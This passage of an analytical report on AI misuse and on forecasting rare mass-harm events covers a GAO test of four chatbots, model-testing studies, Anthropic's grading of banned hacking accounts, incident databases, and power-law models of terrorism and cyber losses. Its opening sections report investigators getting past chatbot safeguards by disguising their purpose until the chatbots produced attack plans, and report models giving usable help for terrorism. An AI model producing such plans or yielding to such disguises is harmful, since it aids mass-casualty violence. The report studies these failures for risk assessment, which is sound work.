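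All four produced plans that the GAO judged feasible, with targets, locations, timing and methods. Each took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked the investigators' account only after it had given them the information. A real attacker would already have had the plan by then, though the developer would have had a record of the conversation and a reason to look at it.

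The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Site visits showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, high walls would have made the targets hard to see, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. These errors are only slightly reassuring, because an attacker could also find them by visiting the sites.

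SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that the GAO had used a paid American account, which the company considers lower risk and moderates differently. That is a poor defence, because an attacker can pay for an account too. Google correctly objected that the test involved earlier models, but newer models may be more capable as well as have better safeguards. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it could not verify the findings.

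The companies' best objection is that the GAO had no control group. Nobody tried to produce the same plans with a search engine, so the test can't show how much the chatbots added. The GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms combined it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". That gain in speed is plausible, but the GAO measured only how long the work took with chatbots.

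The test is also small. If each platform's safeguards had only a 50% chance of failing in a single run, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. The result is strong evidence that trained investigators could get past these safeguards in a single day, but it gives little indication of how often they would. The GAO notes that the time needed to do so could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

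### Asking more than a hundred models

Tech Against Terrorism has tested far more models with a simpler method. In July 2026 it reported sending over 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. According to the German broadcaster DW, 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, whereas ICCT says a third of the models gave helpful responses. A third of all requests could succeed because many models sometimes help or because a few nearly always do. DW's version is safer to use because it makes clear that the percentage refers to requests and gives their number.

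By October the organisation had rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This failure rate and the 32% figure measure different things. A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 overall. That standard is reasonable for mass-casualty subjects, where one good answer may be enough, but the failure rate doesn't estimate how often a terrorist would get help. It also counts every model equally, however many people use it.

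Some of the prompts began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. These are much easier to resist than an investigator who hides the purpose and keeps trying for hours, so a model that answers them has almost no protection. Because an attacker can presumably choose the weakest model available, the worst models on the list may matter more to public safety than the average.

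### What a model will say and what an attacker can do

Neither kind of test measures what attackers achieve. After the chatbot has answered, an attacker must still recognise which parts are wrong, obtain materials, build a device that works, and carry it to the target without a friend, seller or police officer intervening. The GAO's testers stopped once they had a checked plan. The ISWAP fighters went on to training, where eighteen of them died.

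Suppose 100 people each want to bomb a crowded building. Five would succeed with manuals and a search engine, and eight would succeed with a chatbot, so the uplift is three extra bombings. Now suppose the chatbot gives usable answers in every test. The test results would be the same whether five or fifty people succeeded with AI. They show that the information is available, which is a condition for most uplift, but they don't measure how large the uplift is.

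Unlike tests, real cases include the physical work, the police and the attacker's own incompetence, but we can't know how the New Delhi cell would have done without a chatbot. An analyst can use tests to check whether safeguards reliably stop a patient person, and cases to judge how far such people usually get. To measure uplift, researchers would need to give similar people the same task with and without AI, which nobody can do for a real bombing.

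### Where the attackers stopped

The violent users in these cases are a teenager, individual gunmen, a small jihadist cell, an insurgency with AI units, and people trying to build missiles. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any of them came to violence through AI-assisted fraud or hacking. That favours the separate-actors position for the people but not for their tools, since Boko Haram's fighters used the same commercial chatbots as everyone else.

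The people in these cases relied on AI less than the intruders who let agents run whole break-ins. They used it for advice and planning and did the physical work themselves. The attacks that took place were shootings and a bombing, which long predate AI, and the one known attempt at something technically harder failed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that this pattern will continue. It expects extremists to mostly exploit widely available models as opportunities arise, with a result "likely to be cumulative rather than revolutionary".

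Boko Haram's experience fits that forecast well. But a gradual gain in competence and the early stage of a jump would look alike until some group tried a different kind of weapon. Most people in the record so far wanted a better version of an attack they already knew how to carry out. There is much less evidence about what would happen if an organisation with money, territory and patience tried to do something it could not do before.

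## Grading severity and allowing for what the record misses

An analyst learns little from counting cases like these, because a stolen drone design and a lonely person's spending on dating-app coins are different kinds of harm. Deaths and dollars would be the natural units, but most case reports give neither, so analysts grade cases on a scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic investigators, is the most detailed public attempt to do this for AI misuse. It grades 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

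### Scoring a case

Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat profile of the person behind it, how much the model contributed to the harm that person wanted, and the observed or potential impact. The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

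Adding the signals is unusual. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, reasoning that an attack fails if any of the three is missing. The invented cases below compare the two methods. Each signal runs from 0 to 1. The added score is the average of the signals times 100, and the multiplied score is their product times 100.

| Invented case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
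|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware, with no known victim | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A novice accidentally makes an exploit that can spread by itself | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| An intruder steals files from several firms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

Multiplication gives the malware writer a score of zero, although a developer would very much want to catch that person before the malware reaches anyone. Addition keeps the case visible, but it gives all three cases a score of 50, even though only one has victims. The score also doesn't show which case is most likely to end badly. Guru and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

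Forecasting harm does require multiplication. If the malware writer has a 20% chance of launching an attack, the attack has a 30% chance of working, and a successful attack would do $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $300,000. But multiplying doesn't improve the forecast if the analyst enters zero for an unknown. "No known victim" means only that investigators don't know of one, so the right entry is a probability, even a rough one.

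### What the scores showed

The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Most accounts were low-risk in the first period and medium-risk in the second, so most of the movement was from low to medium. This share can jump even when scores rise only slightly, if many accounts start just below medium. It also doesn't measure changes at the top of the scale, where anything resembling mass harm would be.

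When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score and compared it with what remained, the correlation was only 0.28. For the number of techniques an account used, it was 0.27. Each trait therefore accounts for roughly 7 or 8% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the Chinese state campaign, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Its operators stood out because of their orchestration software, which the catalogue has no category for.

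These correlations may be weak partly because everyone in the study had already done enough to get banned. A trait that separates dangerous people from harmless ones can look unimportant in a group where everyone is dangerous. Skill may matter more among all would-be attackers than among these 832.

The best marker of a high score was lateral movement, in which an intruder uses a foothold on one computer to reach others in the same network. Only 54 accounts used a model for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Developing malware, a preparatory step, did little to distinguish the riskiest people, and 560 accounts used a model for it. Requests also shifted towards work inside networks. Between the first and second halves of the period, attempts to discover user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%.

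Part of this result is probably built into the method. Someone moving through a victim's network will tend to score higher on impact, so lateral movement would be expected to go with a high total. The gap is also modest, at ten points. Still, the finding fits the mining data, because an intruder has to spread through a network before shutting it down, whereas almost all hackers, even minor ones, write malware.

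### Which way the record leans

Better detection can look like more misuse, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the rise. An example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier hackers use the service in each half-year, and that nothing about them changes. If the company catches 10% of both groups, it bans 100 low-risk hackers and 50 riskier ones, so a third of the banned accounts are riskier. If it then catches 25% of the riskier group and still 10% of the low-risk group, it bans 100 low-risk hackers and 125 riskier ones, and the riskier share rises to 56%.

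So the company would have had to become two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts, with no improvement on the rest. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic spent part of the year building tools to find this kind of account. A tool that caught more intruders would also produce the shift towards work inside networks, so that shift doesn't show whether the rise is real. Most likely, some of the rise is real, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Every developer's totals of banned accounts have the same weakness, because they depend on how much the developer spends on detection and, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, on criteria that may change over time.

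Selection for publication, by contrast, makes misuse look rarer and more skilled than it is. The 832 accounts are a broader group than the notable cases in Anthropic's reports, but Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, which probably favours long and active misuse over a few clumsy requests. The study also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the people best at hiding are the most likely to be missing.

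Each firm's record also understates schemes that use several companies' models. Adding the firms' totals doesn't fix this, because the same group may appear in more than one record. A single firm's data can also appear in two reports. The American telecoms company Verizon included 793 of Anthropic's banned accounts in its 2026 report on data breaches, and the set of 832 accounts extends that work by one month.

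The record undercounts misuse by an unknown amount because anyone can download and run open-weight models. When an attacker runs one on a private computer, no developer has a log to search, so evidence has to come from victims or security researchers. One example is the claim in the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) that hackers in China had more than doubled their attacks with the help of DeepSeek, which has downloadable versions.

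The record also contains little about misuse of the strongest models. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Fable or Mythos. That case was illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of malicious hacking on the strongest models, and that may well be right, but a less careful developer could later match those models' abilities. The cases collected so far don't show what attackers would do then.

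### The public databases

Public databases avoid some of these problems because they depend mostly on journalists rather than developers. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit reports and human editors sort them into incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in detail in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

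| Database | How cases get in | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit reports and editors sort them | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model grades cases from the AI Incident Database | 1,498 incidents in June, later 1,600 |
| AI Hacking Incidents | Its compiler gathers published reports of cyberattacks | 289 attacks |

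The OECD's total is partly inflated. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can become a new incident, and it takes in articles about general trends. But the total also includes many incidents that hand-curated collections missed. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened and merged the OECD's records with those of two such collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 6,129, or about two thirds, came only from the OECD monitor.

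All of these databases miss far more than that. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of incidents passed each filter, only 12% would reach the database. If half did, fewer than 2% would. Deliberate misuse is likely to be lost at several of these stages. Fraud victims may never learn that they were talking to a machine, and governments may suppress details of terrorist cases for security reasons. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the organisations that provide or deploy the AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents. The incidents that reach the databases tend to be dramatic events with English-speaking victims. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this bias in *RiskNet* by drawing on news in several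 languages, including millions of Chinese articles.

For a forecaster, the most useful of these projects is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, because it adds causes and severity grades to the AI Incident Database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors fill in the database's own classification fields inconsistently. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's June 2026 data, in which malicious actors caused 567 of 1,498 incidents, or 38%. The share is growing. In an earlier version of the tracker, it was 35% overall but 57% for 2025. Of the 426 malicious incidents in that version, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, so the category contains little about weapons or sabotage.

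The tracker grades each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. The scale is ordinal, meaning that the levels are ranked but have no fixed distance between them. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of levels has no clear meaning and a sum doesn't measure total harm. Anyone who needs the number of deaths or the dollars lost has to go back to the individual cases.

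The grades are also rough. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several language models then agreed with the experts' final, negotiated grades at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a reasonable argument for using a model to grade incidents, but the experts' agreement is a low bar. If two experts reading the same reports often disagree, a difference of one level between two incidents means very little, though a large cluster of incidents at level 5 would still be worth noticing.

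### Reading a trend

A rising count can reflect more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use, and Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the last two. Crash data for driverless cars show how this should work. American regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven grew by an estimated factor of 3.3, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

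The same method failed on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms. Attackers don't report how often they try, and their failures mostly go unrecorded, so there is no equivalent of miles driven. The breach counts were poor too. In Verizon's data, recorded breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and rightly declined to say whether the danger had risen or fallen.

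Counts also don't show size, because one entry can cover one victim or thousands. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for 2025 that matched a search for deepfake investment scams, in which criminals use faked video, images or voices to win trust. Together they covered somewhere between 23 and 970,166 victims. In the OECD's monitor, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry for an entire study of 832 accounts.

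Some distortions can be corrected. Reports often arrive weeks or months after an event, which makes the latest months look quieter than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a technique from disease surveillance to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported, and Google search data to allow for surges of public attention. Attention is harder to allow for over several years, because excitement about AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering ordinary cases as the technology becomes routine.

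Changes in the mix of incidents are somewhat more reliable evidence than changes in their number. TIME reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, when the malicious share reached 57%. A general surge of interest in AI would have raised the counts for all these types of incident. But interest can also shift between topics, so this is only moderate evidence that misuse is growing.

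The record of AI hacking has a similar shift. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) described building the site over a few weeks, so the search for early cases came years later and may have missed minor ones that were easy to find at the time. Of the 289 attacks, 201 were reported by only one independent publisher. But the rise in automated attacks fits what Anthropic and Google saw on their own systems, and it is too large to be explained entirely by changes in what gets reported.

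The databases provide a minimum, since the true number of incidents is very unlikely to be lower than a cleaned-up count of recorded ones. This minimum is much closer to the true number for large events than for small ones. A scam that costs one pensioner $2,000 will probably never be recorded, while an attack that killed 60 people would be widely reported. The absence of a recorded AI-assisted attack on that scale is therefore much stronger evidence that none has happened than a low count of minor frauds would be that such frauds are rare, though investigators might still overlook AI's part in a disaster. The recorded cases also include too few small events for each large one, so anyone who fits a distribution to them without a correction will tend to overestimate the ratio of very large incidents to small ones.

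## Extrapolating from many small events to a rare large one

Because records of small events are incomplete, seismologists, hydrologists and insurers ignore events below a certain size, fit a curve to the rest, and extend it to sizes that have occurred once or never. Researchers have done the same for terrorist attacks and computer crime. The method doesn't require a theory of why attackers act as they do, but it assumes that large and small events come from the same process, which is the continuity position.

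### Heavy tails

People's heights lie close to the average, so a bell curve describes them well. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, calculate that if Americans' heights had roughly the same average but followed a heavy-tailed distribution, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Deaths in terrorist attacks are distributed much more like these hypothetical heights than like real ones.

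The heavy-tailed curve in that example is a power law, in which each tenfold rise in size cuts frequency by a constant factor. Above some cut-off size, it has the form:

share of events at least as large as x = (x / cut-off)^−(α − 1)

Here α is the tail exponent, and a lower value means very large events are more common. Events ten times as large are about 25 times rarer when α is 2.4, but only five times rarer when it is 1.7. Some researchers report α and others report α − 1, so readers have to convert figures from different papers to the same form before comparing them.

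When α is 2 or less, the curve has no finite average. The average of the recorded events keeps rising as the record grows, because eventually one event outweighs nearly everything before it.

### Fitting terrorist attacks

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) examines whether an attack the size of 9/11 was an outlier, given the other deadly attacks of the time. The database it uses lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The largest, the September 2001 attack on New York, killed 2,749 people, and the next largest, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 before fitting a curve to the death tolls, so that the event they wanted to explain would not influence the fit.

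They began by choosing the cut-off. If it is too low, the fit includes small attacks that don't follow a power law, and if it is too high, it throws away good data. Their procedure tries each possible value and keeps the one at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. This gave a cut-off of 10 deaths, which left 994 attacks, or 7.5% of the total.

The exponent then comes from a short formula:

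α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(size / cut-off) over the n events)

Suppose only four attacks had occurred, killing 11, 14, 20 and 50 people. The four logarithms add up to 2.73, so α would be 1 + 4/2.73, or 2.46. For the 994 real attacks, Clauset and Woodard obtained 2.4, give or take 0.1, using a version of the formula for whole numbers.

A formula will return an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law, so the next step is to test the fit. Clauset and Woodard generated artificial sets of attacks from the fitted curve and measured how far each set deviated from a power law by chance. About 40% deviated further than the real attacks, so the power law was plausible. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and the stretched exponential were also plausible. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but over the sizes observed so far the three curves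 are almost indistinguishable.

With the exponent in hand, anyone can work out the chance of another 9/11 on a calculator:

- share of attacks with 10 or more deaths that would reach 2,749 = (2,749 / 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385
- chance per deadly attack ≈ 0.000385 × 0.075 ≈ 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000
- expected number from 1968 to 2007 ≈ 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38
- chance of at least one = 1 − e^−0.38 ≈ 32%

This treats α as known exactly. To allow for the uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew a new list of attacks at random from the old one, so that some attacks appeared more than once and others not at all, then refitted the curve and recalculated the chance. After 10,000 repetitions, the power law gave an average of 30%, with 90% of the results between 20 and 41%. When they also chose a new cut-off each time, the average rose to 35% and the range widened to between 18 and 67%. The log-normal gave an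 average of 11%. Their headline range of 11 to 35% covers only these averages, so it understates the full uncertainty.

They concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier. Their best evidence that the method can forecast is a test on attacks recorded before 1998, mostly international, which gave a 48% chance of at least one attack of that size. An analyst who ran the calculation in 1998 would have had good reason to expect an attack much larger than any yet seen, but the result would not have shown who would carry it out or how.

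The same power-law curve implies that about 104 attacks in the 40 years would reach the mass-harm line of 50 deaths, or between two and three a year. That estimate is much more reliable than the one for 9/11, because 50 deaths is only five times the cut-off and the data include many attacks of about that size.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

A forecast also requires a guess at how many attacks there will be. This is the harder part, because the annual number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely due to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard used three scenarios for the number of attacks. In the scenario with 2,000 a year, a decade would bring about 1,650 attacks with 10 or more deaths. The hand calculation then gives a 47% chance of one as large as 9/11, close to the 46% from their full procedure.

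| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in those ten years killed as many people as 9/11. Islamic State came closest in June 2014, when it murdered well over a thousand Iraqi military recruits near Tikrit. Two months later, by most estimates, it killed thousands of Yazidis around Sinjar, but over many days and in many villages. Whether the Sinjar killings count as one event, and whether they count as terrorism or war, depends on the database's rules.

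If the Sinjar killings don't count, the outcome was consistent with the forecast but was only a weak test of it. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gave a 54% chance of a decade without another 9/11, and the log-normal gave 81%. Such a decade therefore favours the log-normal, but with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would take several such decades to choose between the two curves, and terrorism would probably have changed by then.

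### What the critics said

In one of several published replies to "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events", Mohler (2013) points out that the paper's forecasts range from 4% to 94% mainly because nobody knew how many attacks there would be, and that the choice of curve matters less. He used a model in which the rate of attacks drifts over time, and expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with 10 or more deaths in the decade, which is roughly the middle scenario.

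Mohler's more damaging criticism is that the deadliest 40 to 50 bombings depart from the fitted power law. Clauset and Woodard had split the attacks by weapon and estimated that explosives accounted for the largest chance of a 9/11-sized event, at 37%. When Mohler fitted a separate, steeper line to bombings with more than 80 deaths, that chance fell to about 4%. The original fitting procedure set a cut-off that suited the many mid-sized attacks, and the few largest had little influence on it.

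Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) replies that flexible curves are likely to overfit, because raising the cut-off leaves fewer events, and that a simple curve offers some protection. It also concedes that statisticians have no settled way to choose the cut-off. Mohler's line does rest on only 43 bombings. Even so, he seems to me to have the better argument about bombs, because a power law without a ceiling must fail at some size for physical reasons. With α at 2.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills about 37,000 people or more, and no one has explained how a knife or a rifle could do that.

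Schoenberg (2013) suggests using a curve that bends downwards for the largest events, as seismologists do for some earthquake records, and notes that 9/11 might then be an outlier after all. He also observes that the number of attacks visibly changes over time, which bears on the method's most important assumption.

Extrapolating from small events to a large one assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing events stays the same. This assumption fails if either the rate of events or the mix of their sizes changes. A forecaster can use scenarios to handle a changing rate, but a changing mix makes the fitted curve out of date. Gill (2013) doubts that 1968 to 2007 was a single era, because terrorism declined sharply within Western Europe while it grew in Eastern Europe and India. He adds that the databases contain mostly attacks that took place, and few that the attackers cancelled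 or the police stopped.

The evidence that the mix of attack sizes stays stable is stronger than Gill's examples suggest. The share of deadly attacks with 10 or more deaths stayed at about 8% while the number of attacks rose twentyfold. Clauset and colleagues also fitted the curve to successive two-year windows and found no steady trend in the exponent. It did shift once, from about 2 to about 2.5, in 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. With the cut-off held at 10 deaths, that change in record-keeping would reduce the share of attacks reaching 9/11's size about 17-fold. AI incident databases change their sources and rules far more often.

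White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to warn that history can be a poor guide to the future. An analyst in 1864, when no president had been assassinated, would have forecast none over the next 40 years, but there were three. An analyst in 1902 would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

Even the stated uncertainty is sometimes too small. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated 1,000 artificial data sets in each of six set-ups where they knew the right answer, and ran Clauset and Woodard's code on them. In two of the set-ups, the code's 90% intervals contained the right answer only 64% and 71% of the time.

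### Stolen records

Data breaches are the oldest large body of evidence on the size of computer crimes. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations lost personal records. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of b = 0.7 in their notation, or α = 1.7. Because α is below 2, the distribution has no finite average, and total losses grow faster than the number of incidents. Doubling the number of breaches would multiply the records lost by about 2.7.

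That result means that if AI misuse has a heavy tail, the largest event on record will keep getting larger as events accumulate, even if nothing about the attackers changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the rise from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 as a sign that the worst AI incidents are getting worse. They may be, but a few record-setting incidents are weak evidence of it when AI use has grown so fast.

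Maillart and Sornette found that the rate of breaches rose sharply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of breach sizes hardly changed. That distribution was also much the same for companies, universities, governments and medical bodies. They infer that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If so, the size of a theft depends mainly on which organisation the thief breaks into, and a small breach is good evidence about larger ones.

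Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) found, with more data, that this stability did not last. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, they examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and 2015. The number per year barely changed, but α fell from 1.57 to 1.37. On its own, that fall would raise the chance that such a breach exceeds ten million records from about 5% to about 14%. They also found an upper limit on breach size, about 200 million records and rising, which lowers the chance for 2015 to 10%.

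*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports a similar pattern for hacking. Between 2005 and 2017, breaches of more than 10,000 records became 8% more common each year, while breaches of more than a million became 19% more common. At those rates, breaches of more than a million records would become more than five times as common over a decade, while breaches of more than 10,000 would become roughly twice as common.

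Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest disagree with Wheatley and colleagues. Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* reports their finding, based on a log-normal curve, that breaches had become neither more frequent nor, in general, larger. The disagreement probably comes in part from what each group measured. Wheatley and colleagues looked only at the largest breaches, which were less than a tenth of all breaches but held more than 99% of the stolen records, so a typical breach could stay the same size while the worst ones grew. The trend in the largest breaches matters more for a forecast of mass harm.

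A count of stolen records is also a poor measure of damage. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) studied dollar losses using a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events. Only 3,792 of the events, under 3%, had both a recorded loss and the company details the researchers needed.

### Cyber kittens

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, September 2026) extrapolates from smaller cyber losses to very large ones. It uses the insurers' term "cat", short for catastrophe, for a cyber event that costs at least a billion dollars, and "cyber kitten" for a smaller event that still hits more than one organisation. There are too few cats to fit a curve, so the researchers fitted one to the kittens and assumed that the cats lie further along it.

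Henderson and colleagues had a language model read cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those that arose from the same event. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 300 grouped claims found four errors. Insurance payments don't cover the whole loss, because policies have deductibles and limits, so the researchers measured an event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

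Four known catastrophes occurred during the period. Three were attacks on the file-transfer software MOVEit, the payments company Change Healthcare and the car-dealership supplier CDK Global, and the fourth was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The CDK Global attack cost about a billion dollars but ranked only seventh by number of victims, so victim counts are a rough guide to losses.

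The threshold for mass financial harm is a billion dollars, and cyber attacks have evidently crossed it several times already. Extrapolating a curve from smaller losses is therefore useful only for estimating the likelihood of losses far above that threshold.

Henderson and colleagues estimated α at 1.74, almost the same as Maillart and Sornette's figure, though one study counted victim organisations and the other counted stolen records. At this value, each tenfold rise in size makes an event about 5.5 times rarer. Equation 5 in Henderson and colleagues' paper misprints this calculation as 10^−1.74, which would make events ten times as large 55 times rarer. The exponent should be −0.74, which matches the printed answer of 0.183.

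After refitting the curve to 10,000 resampled sets of events, they obtained these average waits for an event of at least each size:

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |

They put the loss from MOVEit at $2 billion, a deliberately high estimate, so the last row means a loss of $200 billion about once every 200 years. They consider this reassuring for insurers, since natural disasters have cost that much twice in the past 20 years.

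I would not take much reassurance from the average wait of 206 years. The standard deviation is three times the average, so the resamples vary enormously. The average wait is the wrong summary for a forecaster because a few extremely long waits can make the danger look much smaller than the evidence suggests. If half the resamples gave a wait of 50 years and half gave 1,000, the average wait would be 525 years, which suggests a chance of about 0.2% a year, but the average chance would be about 1% a year.

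The curve also fits the older record badly. Henderson and colleagues consulted a separate list of cyber catastrophes, which includes nine events in the 28 years from 1998 that were at least ten times the size of MOVEit, if MOVEit's losses are put at $1 billion. Their curve predicts about one. They reply that 82% of all the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 qualifies if the threshold is slightly higher. This is a fair defence of the curve for recent years, but it implies that the process producing these losses changed around 2004, and it could change again.

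There are also reasons to think that 206 years is too short. The log-normal and a power law with a gradual cut-off both fitted slightly, though not significantly, better, and both imply fewer enormous events. Henderson and colleagues add that attacks provoke reactions that limit them. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that had not yet been hit shut down their computers when they heard about the victims.

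### How far AI could move the estimate

The cyber study shows how sensitive the extrapolation is to α. With α at 1.74, the share of MOVEit-sized events that would reach 100 times that size is 100^−0.74, or 3.3%. If AI lowered α to 1.5, the share would be 100^−0.5, or 10%. Starting from one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, the average wait for an event 100 times that size would be about 127 years with α at 1.74 and 42 years with α at 1.5.

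| Assumption | Share reaching 100 times MOVEit | Wait | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.74 | 3.3% | 127 years | 8% |
| α = 1.5 | 10% | 42 years | 21% |
| α = 1.5 and three times as many events | 10% | 14 years | 51% |

The wait in the first row is shorter than Henderson and colleagues' 206 years because it uses the single best estimate of α and so avoids the few very long waits. The table holds the rate of MOVEit-sized events fixed in every row but the last. If AI flattened the whole curve, starting from the smallest events, MOVEit-sized events would also become more common and the waits would be even shorter.

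A fall of 0.24 in the exponent is close to the fall of 0.2 that Wheatley and colleagues measured for data breaches over eight years, before attackers had language models. If AI mainly replaces attackers' labour, as most of the reported intrusions suggest, it will raise the number of events and leave α unchanged. But the thefts that reached thousands of organisations through one supplier are a reason to think α might fall.

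Insurers could probably tell an exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.74 after several years of claims. The uncertainty in an estimated exponent α is roughly (α − 1) divided by the square root of the number of events, so about 40 new events above the cut-off would give an uncertainty of 0.12, small enough to tell the two values apart with reasonable confidence. Henderson and colleagues found about 30 events a year, though not all of them lie above the cut-off. But AI is improving too quickly for several years of claims to be a reliable guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this objection to actuarial models of AI agents in general, noting that the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

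### Whether AI misuse has enough events of its own

The *AI Hacking Incidents* list alone records 289 attacks that misused AI, but fitting a distribution to such events requires measuring the size of each one on a common scale. Neither ranked severity grades nor ransom demands provide that scale.

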